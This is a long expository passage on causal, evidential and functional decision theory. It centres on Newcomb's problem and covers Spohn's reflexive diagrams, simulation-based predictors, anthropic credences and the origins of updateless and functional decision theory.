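Gauthier, McClennen, Fisher and Meacham change the rule for assessing acts. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) keeps CDT's rule and changes the causal diagram. Spohn had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to find it "self-pitying" to complain that the predictor rewards irrationality.

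The usual diagram of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the act, the prediction and the payout. Arrows run from the act and the prediction to the payout, but no arrow connects the act with the prediction. Spohn adds two principles that many versions of CDT share. The agent assigns no probabilities to the acts she is deciding about, and nothing in her diagram causes those acts. Anything the act does not cause is therefore probabilistically independent of it, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

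A *reflexive* diagram also has a node for the decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intention that produce the act. Each act has exactly one decision node as its direct cause, but a decision can have other effects, since people's intentions show in their faces and gestures. The verdict depends on where the decision node is relative to the scan or the prediction.

| Case | What causes what | What CDT recommends |
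|---|---|---|
| Toxin, decision at the glass | The decision follows the scan and causes only the act | Do not drink |
| Toxin, decision before midnight | The decision causes both the scan result and the act | Drink |
| Newcomb, hidden common cause | An earlier factor causes the prediction and the decision; the decision causes the act | Take both boxes |
| Newcomb, decision as common cause | The decision causes both the prediction and the act | Take one box |

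The philosopher Ellery Eells had drawn the diagram with the hidden factor in 1982. He advised taking both boxes because an agent who knows her own decision situation learns nothing more about that factor from her act. This is the same reasoning as in the tickle defence.

Spohn proposes that the decision itself is the common cause. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with a probability of 90% for someone who has decided on one box, and 10% for someone who has decided on both. Deciding on one box is then worth $900,000, and deciding on both $101,000. These numbers are the same as in EDT, but here they measure what the decision causes.

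Spohn still agrees with CDT that the smoker in the smoking lesion case should keep smoking. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke.

The last step is to turn the reflexive diagram back into an ordinary one by removing the decision node. This node is a common cause of the act and the prediction, which stay correlated after it is removed, so the ordinary diagram needs an arrow between them. Spohn draws the arrow from the act to the prediction, against the order of time, because CDT treats acts as uncaused and deletes any arrow that points to one. An arrow from the prediction to the act would be deleted, and the correlation would be lost. Spohn's arrow represents only the shared cause, not backward causation. The ordinary rule of CDT recommends one box when applied to this diagram.

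Spohn argues that the reversed arrow treats all side effects of a decision alike. If a side effect came after the act, its arrow would run from the act and would survive the deletion, and timing should not change the causal structure. A two-boxer can reply that a side effect of a decision is not an effect of the act, whenever it occurs. If a guest's decision to leave a party shows in her face and offends the host, staying after all will not undo the offence. Spohn's diagram gives the right advice only if an agent cannot decide on one act and then do another.

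Spohn accepts this and makes it part of the meaning of "decided". A person who has decided also intends to keep to the decision and refuses to reconsider it. A woman may sincerely promise to marry and then change her mind two weeks later, but if she had expected to decide again when she promised, she would not yet have decided.

This demand suits the toxin puzzle, because the billionaire asks for an early decision. It suits Newcomb's problem less well, because the chooser may first hear of the problem when the boxes are already in front of her. Spohn therefore needs the idea of a latent view, and compares it to the belief people hold, before anyone asks them, that there are no polar bears in Africa. Spohn concedes this may be the weak part of the account.

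### Whether the chooser can reconsider

Neal objects to exactly this part, on the grounds that people can reconsider. In Neal's version of the problem, participants get pencil, paper and ample time after the predictor has filled the boxes, and they are free to reach a conclusion they have never held before. Neal means "free" in the ordinary sense, which doesn't require their choices to be undetermined.

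One could try to save Spohn's diagram by leaving the person no time to reconsider. Peter Slezak suggested a predictor that reads a decision from brain activity 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person becomes aware of it. The decision would then cause both the forecast and the act, as Spohn wants. Neal finds it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between prediction and choice. The problem is about what to do on reflection, so the person must have time to reflect.

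The predictor's success does not show that Spohn is right. If forecasts are accurate even for people who reconsider at length, something about those people must have caused both the forecast and the eventual choice. That cause could have been a decision, but it could also have been a set of mental habits that later led them to one, in which case Eells's diagram fits and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal's objection therefore does not apply to the toxin puzzle or to any Newcomb problem in which the chooser made up her mind before the forecast.

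The theory also lacks a rule that covers all the decisions of an agent who faces several in a row, and Spohn writes that nobody knows what that rule is. According to *reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, a post on LessWrong, Spohn has led a research project on the subject since 2020, but its website listed no results.

### Sjölander's model: how strong the influence must be

Spohn's diagrams show which way the influence runs but not how strong it has to be. The threshold for Δ, the effect of a population's decision theory on the forecasts, comes from the model that Sjölander published in June 2026. It has six variables:

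- G: background factors that the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education
- D: the decision theory that the agent follows
- M: the agent's own model of the world
- Y: the prediction, 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing
- A: the act, coded in the same way
- U: the agent's winnings, equal to xA + z(1 − Y), where x is the small sum and z the large one

The background factors can influence the theory, the agent's model, the prediction and the act. The theory can influence the agent's model, the act and, crucially, the prediction.

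Now suppose that somebody sets the decision theory of the whole population. If everyone follows CDT, everyone takes both boxes, and the average winnings are x + z × (1 − P(Y = 1 under CDT)). If everyone follows EDT and the predictor is accurate enough, everyone takes one box, and the average is z × (1 − P(Y = 1 under EDT)). Subtracting the second average from the first gives x − zΔ, where

Δ = P(Y = 1 under CDT) − P(Y = 1 under EDT)

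This difference is positive only if Δ < x/z, which is where the threshold of 0.001 comes from.

| Δ | Average gain or loss per person from following CDT instead of EDT |
|---|---|
| 0 | +$1,000 |
| 0.0005 | +$500 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.01 | −$9,000 |
| 0.8 | −$799,000 |

Δ is easy to confuse with the difference that determines what EDT recommends. EDT favours one box if a two-boxing forecast is more common among two-boxers than among one-boxers by more than x/z. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time about both groups, that difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. It is measured in the population as it is, whereas Δ is how much the forecasts would change if somebody changed the population's theory. For the predictor that goes only by age, sex and education, the difference could be 0.8 even though Δ is zero, and teaching people EDT would make each of them $1,000 poorer.

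The model assumes that agents are right about whatever their theory requires them to know, so followers of EDT know the true correlations and followers of CDT know the true causal effects. It also assumes that followers of any two theories that recommend the same act receive the same forecasts, so one kind of two-boxer cannot be harder to predict than another. Agents choose once and independently of each other.

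Under these assumptions, a theory that mixes the two acts can sometimes do better than CDT or EDT. Suppose a theory recommends two-boxing with probability p, and q(p) is the resulting chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. Average winnings are then xp + z(1 − q(p)), and the best p can lie where the slope of q equals x/z. If q(p) were p², for example, the best p would be 0.0005, which would earn 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

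Sjölander's measure can show which decision theory a legislator or school system should promote to make people as rich as possible on average. It does not settle what someone in front of the boxes should take. She already has her decision theory, and whatever influence it had on the forecast is in the past. If she changes only her act in the model, from taking one box to taking both, her winnings go up by x. An official could without contradiction promote one-boxing in schools and privately advise each graduate to take both boxes, provided that the predictor never learned of the private advice.

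Someone who expects to meet a predictor next year is in a position between the official's and the chooser's. She can still train herself, so she has to ask how much the training would change the forecast about *her*. That effect may differ a good deal from the population's average.

### Whether a good disposition makes its acts rational

Parfit thought it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In an example from *Reasons and Persons*, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him obviously irrational for a while, so threats no longer work on him. He is rational to take the drug, even though what he then does under its influence is irrational.

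Parfit argued this against Gauthier with a case about two people on an island. One has a bomb and forces the other to work by threatening to blow them both up. The worker manages to become someone who visibly ignores threats, which is well worth doing because it should end the threats. Then, by some mistake, the other man threatens him anyway. Gauthier's principle implies that ignoring the threat is rational because it was rational to acquire the disposition. Parfit found this incredible, since the worker would die for nothing when he could comply and live.

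Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, draws the same distinction with a smaller sum. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is certain she will never be in this position again. Known refusers rarely get blackmailed, but she is already being blackmailed and cannot choose to avoid it. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay, but admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

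Schwarz grants that it is reasonable to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent so that it does well over its lifetime. The answer depends on the environment. If somebody gave bad options to one-boxers and excellent ones to followers of CDT, the engineer should not build a one-boxer. The engineer could also leave the decision rule alone and change what the agent cares about. Suppose twins face five years each in prison if both confess and one year each if neither does, while a lone confessor goes free and the other twin serves ten. If each twin minds the other's sentence as much as her own, she will find staying silent at least as good as confessing, whatever the other does. Similarly, a follower of CDT with enough pride will refuse blackmail. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but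 Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours.

William MacAskill proposes a general form of this answer, which he calls global CDT. It assesses acts, dispositions and decision procedures separately, each by its own causal effects. Paying at the cash machine is then a bad act that comes from a good disposition, which is not a contradiction.

Defenders of Gauthier and McClennen can reply that a rational agent cannot separate the verdict on the act from the verdict on the disposition in this way. If the man in the desert believes that keeping his money will be rational once he is in town, and he is disposed to do what is rational, then he is disposed to keep it, and the stranger will notice. To acquire the better disposition, he must either bind himself by some outside device or stop being guided by CDT when he arrives. Judging acts and dispositions separately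 therefore allows a disposition to be rational by CDT's standards even though no one can have it while following CDT.

Parfit would accept this and deny that it refutes anything. A theory about what people have reason to do can be true even if it implies that they would do better not to be guided by it. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, wants a closer tie between rationality and success, but does not think that the money EDT's followers win in Newcomb's problem vindicates the theory, because their success does not generalise to other problems.

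As far as ordinary causation goes, Parfit and Schwarz seem to be right. The disposition affects the forecast, and the forecast affects the situation, but the later act affects neither. Someone who thinks the man should pay once he is safe in town needs a further premise, such as Gauthier's principle or McClennen's view that a plan has authority over the person who made it. The dispute has limited practical importance because both sides would tell him to become a payer while he is still in the desert, though they would give different advice to an agent who never had the chance to become one beforehand.

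### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

A computer program that can edit its own code can easily acquire a disposition. Brian Skyrms asked in 1982 whether a decision rule would recommend itself to an agent that could choose which rule to use from then on. CDT often would not recommend itself. Meacham gives the example of Eve, who would do better by CDT's own standard if she followed a rule that made her stop after a hundred pieces. An agent that expects to meet predictors is in a similar position.

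Suppose that a program following CDT can rewrite itself on Monday, and that all predictors are 90% accurate. One predictor will scan the program on Tuesday and fill the boxes based on the scan. The code the program chooses on Monday will causally affect that prediction. Code that one-boxes is therefore worth $900,000 and code that two-boxes $101,000, so CDT recommends code that one-boxes.

A different predictor scanned the program on Sunday. It foresaw the rewriting, worked out what the new code would do, and filled its boxes the same day. Nothing the program does on Monday can change what is in them. With this predictor, one-boxing code would cost the program $1,000 and gain it nothing, so CDT recommends code that takes both boxes. The predictor will usually have foreseen this, in which case the program will leave with $1,000.

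The rewritten program thus one-boxes only when the forecast depends on its state after the rewrite. It doesn't matter when the predictor issues the forecast. If the second predictor had waited until Wednesday to fill the boxes, using only its Sunday scan, the program would still take both. On LessWrong this agent is called "Son-of-CDT", and those who believe in logical dependence regard its different treatment of the two predictors as a defect inherited from CDT. The predictors are equally accurate and offer the same prizes, and the program would be richer if it one-boxed for both. A defender of CDT will answer that Monday is not an arbitrary cutoff, because the program's influence over its own code begins then.

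The same cutoff applies to copies. If someone duplicates the program on Tuesday, both copies will have the code it chose on Monday, so CDT favours choosing code that cooperates with copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if someone duplicated the program on Sunday, and each copy rewrites itself on Monday without contact with the other, neither can causally affect what the other becomes. With Lewis's payoffs, each will choose code that defects against the other and get $1,000, even though two programs running the same code on the same input were always going to make the same choice.

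## From 2005: predictors that may be running a copy of the chooser

CDT recommends taking both boxes because the predictor has already made its forecast when the chooser deliberates. That reasoning depends on her knowing that she is deliberating after the forecast. If the predictor makes its forecast by running a detailed simulation of her, a simulated person has the same thoughts before the forecast, and she may be that person. Her choice would then cause the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, without backward causation.

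### How hard the prediction would be

In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this idea to defend taking one box while still believing that the future does not affect the past. He starts by arguing that the prediction is difficult, because a chooser can base her decision on anything she remembers. She might think of a summer camp, a counsellor she disliked there and the candy bars she hid from him, count the letters in the three names, and take one box because the total is odd. A predictor that reliably foresees this must know about the camp and where her thoughts will wander. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", after a term from the theory of computation, because anyone who can predict this choice can predict everything else about her too.

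Aaronson also defines a person as anything that suffices to predict that person's behaviour. By this definition, a perfect simulation of the chooser is the chooser, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. The chooser cannot prove she is the original by pinching herself, because the simulated chooser does and feels the same.

*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) gives much the same argument, which Neal had first written up some twenty years earlier in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected. Neal thought that philosophers had neglected to ask how the predictor could be so accurate, and that the only plausible method was to measure the chooser's brain and simulate it. The simulation would be conscious if functionalism is true, meaning that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made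 of.

This undermines the story of the friend who can see into the boxes and would always advise taking both. If the chooser is in the simulation, the friend may not be there. A friend who was there and understood the situation would advise her to take only one box.

### The sum at even odds

Suppose the chooser has a credence (a degree of belief) of one half that she is the simulation. Suppose also that she wants the real chooser to get the money, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, taking one box instead of both gains the real chooser $1,000,000, because the predictor then fills the opaque box. If she is the real chooser, it loses $1,000. The expected gain is

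0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

so CDT recommends taking one box. The dominance argument no longer applies, because neither act is better in every state she considers possible. Nor does she need even odds. One-boxing comes out ahead whenever her credence in being the simulation is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

In the 2026 paper on when to take one box and when to take two, Neal points out that this $499,500 does not depend on the predictor's accuracy, R. EDT puts the gain at $999,000 × R, which is about twice as much when R is close to 1. The figures differ because CDT counts only the effects of one instance's choice, while EDT also treats that choice as evidence about what the other instance does. If both instances take one box, the total gain is 2 × $499,500 = $999,000.

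Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, contrast this argument with accounts that rest on logical dependence. In the argument above, a simulated chooser influences only the prediction, a real chooser influences only which boxes she takes, and the chooser doesn't know which of the two she influences. In functional decision theory, she chooses the output of a computation, and that output determines both the prediction and her act. In Spohn's account, her decision likewise causes both. With a perfect predictor, these accounts don't need to average over whether she is simulated or real, because taking one box both gains the million and gives up the thousand.

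The simulation argument therefore needs only ordinary causation. It doesn't require working out what would have happened if a function had returned a value that it could not return. But the advice depends on the chooser not knowing whether she is the real one or the simulation. If she found out that she was the real one, then under CDT she should take both boxes, even though any logical dependence between her and the simulation would be unchanged.

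### A predictor who is right 75% of the time

Cooper and colleagues next consider a predictor that fills the opaque box with 75% probability if the chooser takes one box and 25% if she takes both. The ex ante optimal policy is to take one box, which has an expected value of $750,000, against $251,000 for taking both. The predictor can get this accuracy by tossing a fair coin. On heads, it ignores the chooser and fills the box with 50% probability. On tails, it simulates her and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box.

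To apply CDT, the chooser needs a credence that she is the simulation, and philosophers disagree about what it should be. Her position is like that of Sleeping Beauty in a puzzle Adam Elga published in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget the first waking before the second. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a credence of 1/2, since she knew all along that she would wake and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads.

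In the Newcomb case, one chooser deliberates if the coin lands heads, and two do if it lands tails. Both camps split their credence in tails evenly between being the real chooser and being the simulation.

| | Heads, real | Tails, real | Tails, simulated | Gain from taking one box, under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $332,667 |

A thirder and a halfer who follow CDT both take one box here, but they can choose differently when the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose it simulates the chooser with a probability of 0.15% and otherwise fills the box at random, which makes it right 50.075% of the time. A policy of one-boxing is still worth $500 more than two-boxing. The thirder calculates that one-boxing gains about $499 and takes one box. The halfer, whose credence in being the simulation is 0.075%, calculates that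 one-boxing loses about $249 and takes both boxes.

The thirder's sum agrees with the ex ante one because it weights each possible instance by the expected number of such instances. With the 75% predictor there are on average 1.5 choosers, and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000, the difference in expected payoff between the two policies.

### How far suitable beliefs can take CDT

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had shown in 1997 that this agreement is general, provided that the problem depends on the agent's policy only through exact copies. Cooper and colleagues asked whether it holds for other kinds of dependence, such as that between similar people. Their ex ante standard is evidential. It measures how well an agent can expect to do given that she has a certain policy, so it would favour one-boxing even if the predictor had relied on a DNA sample taken at birth. A defender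 of CDT may not want to meet this standard.

They also use a version of CDT that permits a policy if an agent who expects to follow it everywhere else has no reason to depart from it at her current decision point. More than one policy can pass this test.

Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea decides once. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. She may randomise, and she thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

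F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora behaves exactly as if, on each occasion, she ran three simulations of her sister Dorothea, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it with probability 1/6. So although Theodora is not a copy of Dorothea, Dorothea can reason as though there were seven instances of herself, six of them inside Theodora, and give each a credence of 1/7.

With these beliefs CDT permits three policies:

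| Probability of cooperating | Dorothea's ex ante expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best possible, and the middle one is the worst. Never cooperating passes the test because a simulated Dorothea who expects the other two simulations to defect cannot change the majority. So CDT, even with suitable beliefs, only permits Dorothea to follow the best policy and does not direct her to it.

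If the dependence is a certain kind of polynomial in the probabilities of the acts, as F is, a finite number of simulations can reproduce it exactly, and CDT then permits every ex ante optimal policy. If the dependence is merely continuous, so that small changes in policy never produce sudden jumps, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. As the approximations improve, some of the policies that CDT permits in them converge on the ex ante optimal ones.

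If the dependence is differentiable, that is, has a definite rate of change at every policy, no approximation is needed. For this case, Cooper and colleagues define a rule called "generalised generalised thirding", which does not require explicit simulations. It weights each expected instance of another system by a number that depends on how that system's behaviour changes when the agent's policy changes slightly. CDT then permits exactly those policies at which the ex ante expected value does not slope upwards in the direction of any act. These include every optimal policy, but also some bad ones, because a slope of zero is enough. Dorothea's worst policy qualifies because the slope is also zero at that minimum.

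The approach can fail when the dependence is discontinuous, as it is in Nozick's original essay. Neal notes that Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the chooser randomises. Someone certain to take one box can therefore expect the million, while someone with a 99.99% probability of taking one box can expect it to be empty.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, in at least one problem with a discontinuous dependence, CDT rules out the only optimal policy whatever the agent believes, provided her beliefs meet two modest conditions. She must give some credence to being any exact copy of her that has a chance of existing, and must think that choosing an act makes that copy likelier to perform it. She must also give no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising. The theorem does not show that CDT fails in every problem with a discontinuous dependence.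 The positive results also assume that the instances randomise independently of one another, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary too.

Another difficulty in treating these credences as ordinary beliefs is that infinitely many models fit the same dependence. For example, Theodora might run four simulations and ignore one, and Dorothea's credence in being herself would then fall from 1/7 to 1/9. CDT would still permit the same policies, so the mathematics is unharmed. But if there is a fact about which instance Dorothea is, it is odd that she can choose among so many credences without evidence favouring any of them.

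### Neal's distinction between statistics and simulated thought

According to Neal's 2026 paper, the right choice depends on how the predictor works. A predictor can be right about 75% of the time without simulating anyone. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor who always forecasts the more common choice in each category correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If the predictor instead forecasts one-boxing for a random 14% of the first category, it correctly predicts about 77% of each group.

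To learn these percentages, the predictor would have to deceive many people into believing they faced an accurate predictor, then watch what they chose. Neal regards this as difficult and unscrupulous but feasible with present-day means. Nothing in the procedure deliberates as the chooser does, so she has no reason to suspect that she is part of it. CDT tells her to take both boxes, and Neal agrees.

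The case for this begins with a variant of the smoking lesion in which the lesion affects which decision theory people follow rather than how much they want to smoke. The tickle defence fails here, but Neal would still smoke, because smoking does not cause the disease.

The next case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. It fills all the opaque boxes if most people in the population would take one box, and none of them otherwise. Participants know that 80% of the population would choose the same way, but not which way. Someone who considers herself typical should be 80% confident that most people would choose as she does, whichever choice she makes, so EDT favours one-boxing. Yet every participant finds the same thing in the opaque box, and the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, so the argument from wealth does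 not support one-boxing here.

It does seem to have some force when the predictor uses many categories, because one-boxers as a group then do end up richer. Neal attributes this to the categories they belong to. In a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, for example, the two groups' descendants might differ in their religion, their reading and perhaps also in how they reason about boxes. A predictor might do well there by consulting church lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal argues that if a townswoman knew exactly how her background was linked to the forecast, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the links are, she should also take both without knowing them.

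Ahmed rejects a similar inference by John Pollock. Before the chooser has the information, her act is evidence about what is in the box. Afterwards it is not, so different acts can be rational at the two times. Neal's examples will persuade people who already think that evidence without influence gives no reason to act. A consistent follower of EDT can take one box even in the impersonal problem.

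Neal extends the argument to the Prisoner's Dilemma between people who are merely alike. If two embezzlers resemble each other, one's choice predicts her partner's no better than it predicts the choice of any other embezzler of that type. Neither has reason to think she might be the other, so Neal thinks both should defect.

Neal thinks a predictor cannot achieve an accuracy of something like 99.99% using statistics. Some people's choices depend on whether they happen to recall a particular memory or whether a pencil lead breaks during a calculation, so the predictor must simulate both the brain and the room. A perfect simulation of a person is impossible because quantum physics does not allow anyone to copy a physical state exactly without disturbing it. Nobody knows whether a less exact simulation would be accurate enough. A program on an ordinary computer would be easy to copy, but Neal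 sets that case aside, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

If the predictor simulates the chooser's thoughts, the even-odds calculation applies and CDT recommends one-boxing. Many people find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong, and defenders of EDT can cite this intuition as support. If Neal is right that such accuracy requires simulating the chooser's thoughts, both theories recommend one-boxing in that case, so the intuition does not favour EDT over CDT.

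However, a predictor's accuracy alone does not show how it makes its predictions. A predictor might simulate the chooser almost perfectly but rely on a careless assistant who fills the boxes wrongly 30% of the time. This predictor would be right less often than the one that used two categories, but CDT would still recommend taking one box.

### Several unreliable simulations

With a single simulation, the chooser gains nothing by randomising. If she takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the box with the same probability, and her expected payoff is $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 1.

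A predictor whose simulations are imperfect may run several and go by the majority. Neal works out the case of three, in which the real chooser and all the simulations randomise independently with the same p. The probability that at least two simulations take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real chooser can expect $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). The best p is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes roughly once in 6,000 times. It is worth $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box.

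Randomising helps because the other two simulations outvote a single one that takes both boxes. The opaque box is empty only if at least two do so, which happens about once in 12 million times and costs the chooser about 8 cents on average. Her own occasional two-boxing earns her about 17 cents on average. If the transparent box held $100,000 instead, the best policy would be to take both boxes about once in 59 times, for an average gain of about $840.

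A participant who follows CDT can reach the same answer during her deliberation. She has a credence of 1/4 that she is real, in which case taking one box costs her $1,000. She has a credence of 3/4 that she is one of the simulations, and her choice then matters only if the other two disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from taking one box is

−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

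which is zero at the p that is best for the real chooser. If she leans towards a lower p, one-boxing looks better to her, and if she leans towards a higher one, two-boxing does, so her deliberation brings her back to it.

Neal takes this to refute the idea that the real and simulated choosers are one person who must make a single choice. It does show that their acts need not match. But someone who believes in logical dependence can reply that the view only requires the two to share a policy, and that they do. Hofstadter's players shared a policy in this way when each rolled a die to decide whether to send a telegram.

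### Whether the predictor has to create a mind

A reader of Aaronson's post objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, and might need only a small part of the chooser's brain to do so. Aaronson replied that the chooser could make the choice depend on any feeling or memory she liked. Another reader doubted this, arguing that people have limited computing power and cannot base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. The first reader later added that if the argument became famous, the predictor could check whether the chooser knew and accepted it.

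These objections succeed for many choosers. Someone who could decide by counting the letters in a counsellor's name, but never would, is not hard to predict on that account. Someone with a settled opinion about Newcomb's problem will probably reveal it in a questionnaire, which a predictor can use without running a copy of her.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps still identify with the prediction. If she should decide what to identify with only by how it behaves, then anything sure to act as she does should count as an exact copy. This makes the argument much more general but also much less plausible, because a chooser who notices that she is weighing reasons has excellent evidence that she is not an entry in a questionnaire.

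The objection is weaker when she does not know the predictor's method. A thirder who follows CDT takes one box if she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the predictor runs a conscious simulation of her, since the large prize is a thousand times the small one. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the chance would have to be above 10%. Neal's advice to take both boxes therefore applies to people who are nearly certain that the predictor relies on statistics.

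### Whether the simulation would care, and whether the chooser can know that she is real

The predictor will presumably switch off the simulated chooser once she has decided, so she will never spend the million. Neal grants that if a chooser wouldn't care about the real person were she the simulation, she should decide as though she were real. CDT then tells her to take both boxes. Aaronson simply assumes that the simulated chooser's goal is to maximise the real one's earnings. In 2006, Neal supposed that the simulated chooser would feel sympathy for the real one, or had already meant to give the money to charity. In 2026, Neal argued that it would be bizarre and perhaps incoherent for her not to care. The two have almost the same thoughts, and people change from minute to minute, so anyone who cared only about the exact person she is now would have no reason to care about her own future.

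If she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser, CDT favours one box even if, as the simulation, she would value a dollar for the real chooser at only slightly more than a thousandth of a dollar for herself. Still, decision theory usually takes an agent's aims as given, and the argument does not apply to someone who cares only about the instance she happens to be.

A chooser who thinks computer simulations have no experiences might also be confident that she is real, because she is having experiences. Neal agrees that such a person should treat the simulation like a statistical forecast and take both boxes. With the usual prizes, though, her credence in being the simulation has to be below 1/1001, so she must be more than 99.9% sure of a disputed theory of consciousness. She might worry instead that the whole scenario is a simulation, with no real chooser and no money. Neal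 says this would be a major concern in practice but leaves it out of the analysis. It would not affect the comparison, because neither act would then earn anyone anything.

If the real chooser had a reliable sign that she was real, and the simulation lacked it, the argument would give her no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. Under CDT, she should then take both boxes, even if the predictor had run an otherwise perfect simulation of her an hour before.

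## From 2006: choosing the output of a computation that has many instances

The simulation argument fails for a chooser who knows she is not a simulation. Several theorists, most of them outside academic philosophy, think she should still take one box. On their view, she is choosing what a computation returns for a certain input, rather than a single physical act. The predictor has already run that computation or an accurate model of it, so her choice determines the prediction as well as her act, whichever instance she is.

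### From Drescher to functional decision theory

The computer scientist Gary Drescher defended an early form of this idea in *Good and Real* (2006), a book about choice and ethics in a deterministic world. He argued that an act can be a means to a goal without causing that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares count the book as a forerunner of their theory and take from it a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

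Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the forum LessWrong, kept mentioning a "timeless decision theory" there without publishing it. In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai, who saw little hope that it would appear soon, posted an alternative on the forum, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In it, the agent is a program, S, whose input X contains all the agent's memories and sensory data. The agent chooses what S should return for X by working out what would follow from each possible output. Any program that calls S, or a logically equivalent subroutine, with input X will receive the chosen output.

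Dai treats the physical universe as a program of this sort, with S running somewhere inside it, perhaps in several places. The agent has a list of programs that the universe might be, and a utility function over the ways they might run. For each possible output, it estimates how these programs would run, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai assigns the estimates to a "mathematical intuition" but does not specify how it works.

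Dai's rule has no separate step for updating on evidence. Suppose a program must output the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red, and it gets a higher score for a more accurate answer. The urn started with five red and five white balls, which are drawn without replacement. If the first three draws were red, the best output is 2/7, because it gives the highest average score over all the orders in which the balls might be drawn. Ordinary updating gives the same figure. Dai's proposal later became known as updateless decision theory.

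Yudkowsky responded with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and then a long paper, *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010). He argued that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it implements, in every instance and simulation of that computation. Dai had said much the same, but Yudkowsky added a way to represent the computation in a causal graph and so distinguish predictors from lesions.

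Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) introduced their approach as "functional decision theory" (FDT) and announced an article by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarises FDT as the view that an agent should choose whichever output of her algorithm does the most good when every instance of the algorithm returns it.

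Yudkowsky and Soares supplied a formula and a fuller defence, but had trouble publishing them in philosophy journals. Schwarz refereed their paper for one journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it because it had already been through one round. The theory reached a leading philosophy journal when *The Journal of Philosophy* published a version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

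### Two calculators

Yudkowsky argued in a 2010 paper that ordinary causal graphs leave something out. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. A woman has inspected both, transistor by transistor, but has not done the sum. A reliable source tells her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. She should give each number a probability of 50% but be practically certain that both calculators will show the same one. They will display it at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them in time.

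Causal graphs normally obey the causal Markov condition. If neither of two variables affects the other, and somebody knows the values of all their causes, any remaining uncertainty about one should be independent of the uncertainty about the other. The woman knows the physical state of both calculators, so a graph with only physical nodes would imply a 25% probability that the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168. By that reasoning she should pay up to $25 for a ticket that wins $100 in that event, but she would be foolish to pay even ten cents for it.

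The fact that both calculators came from the same factory doesn't explain why their displays are correlated, because she already knows everything the factory did to them. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs another node, for the result of the abstract computation 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. Her uncertainty about that result explains the correlation.

This is a good argument about what to believe, but timeless decision theory needs a further step. In the theory, the agent's decision is the output of such a computation, and she evaluates her options by setting the node for that output. Yudkowsky acknowledges that someone can use these diagrams without accepting the theory. A follower of CDT could add the node to her graph, agree that it explains the predictor's success, and still compare her options by changing only her own act.

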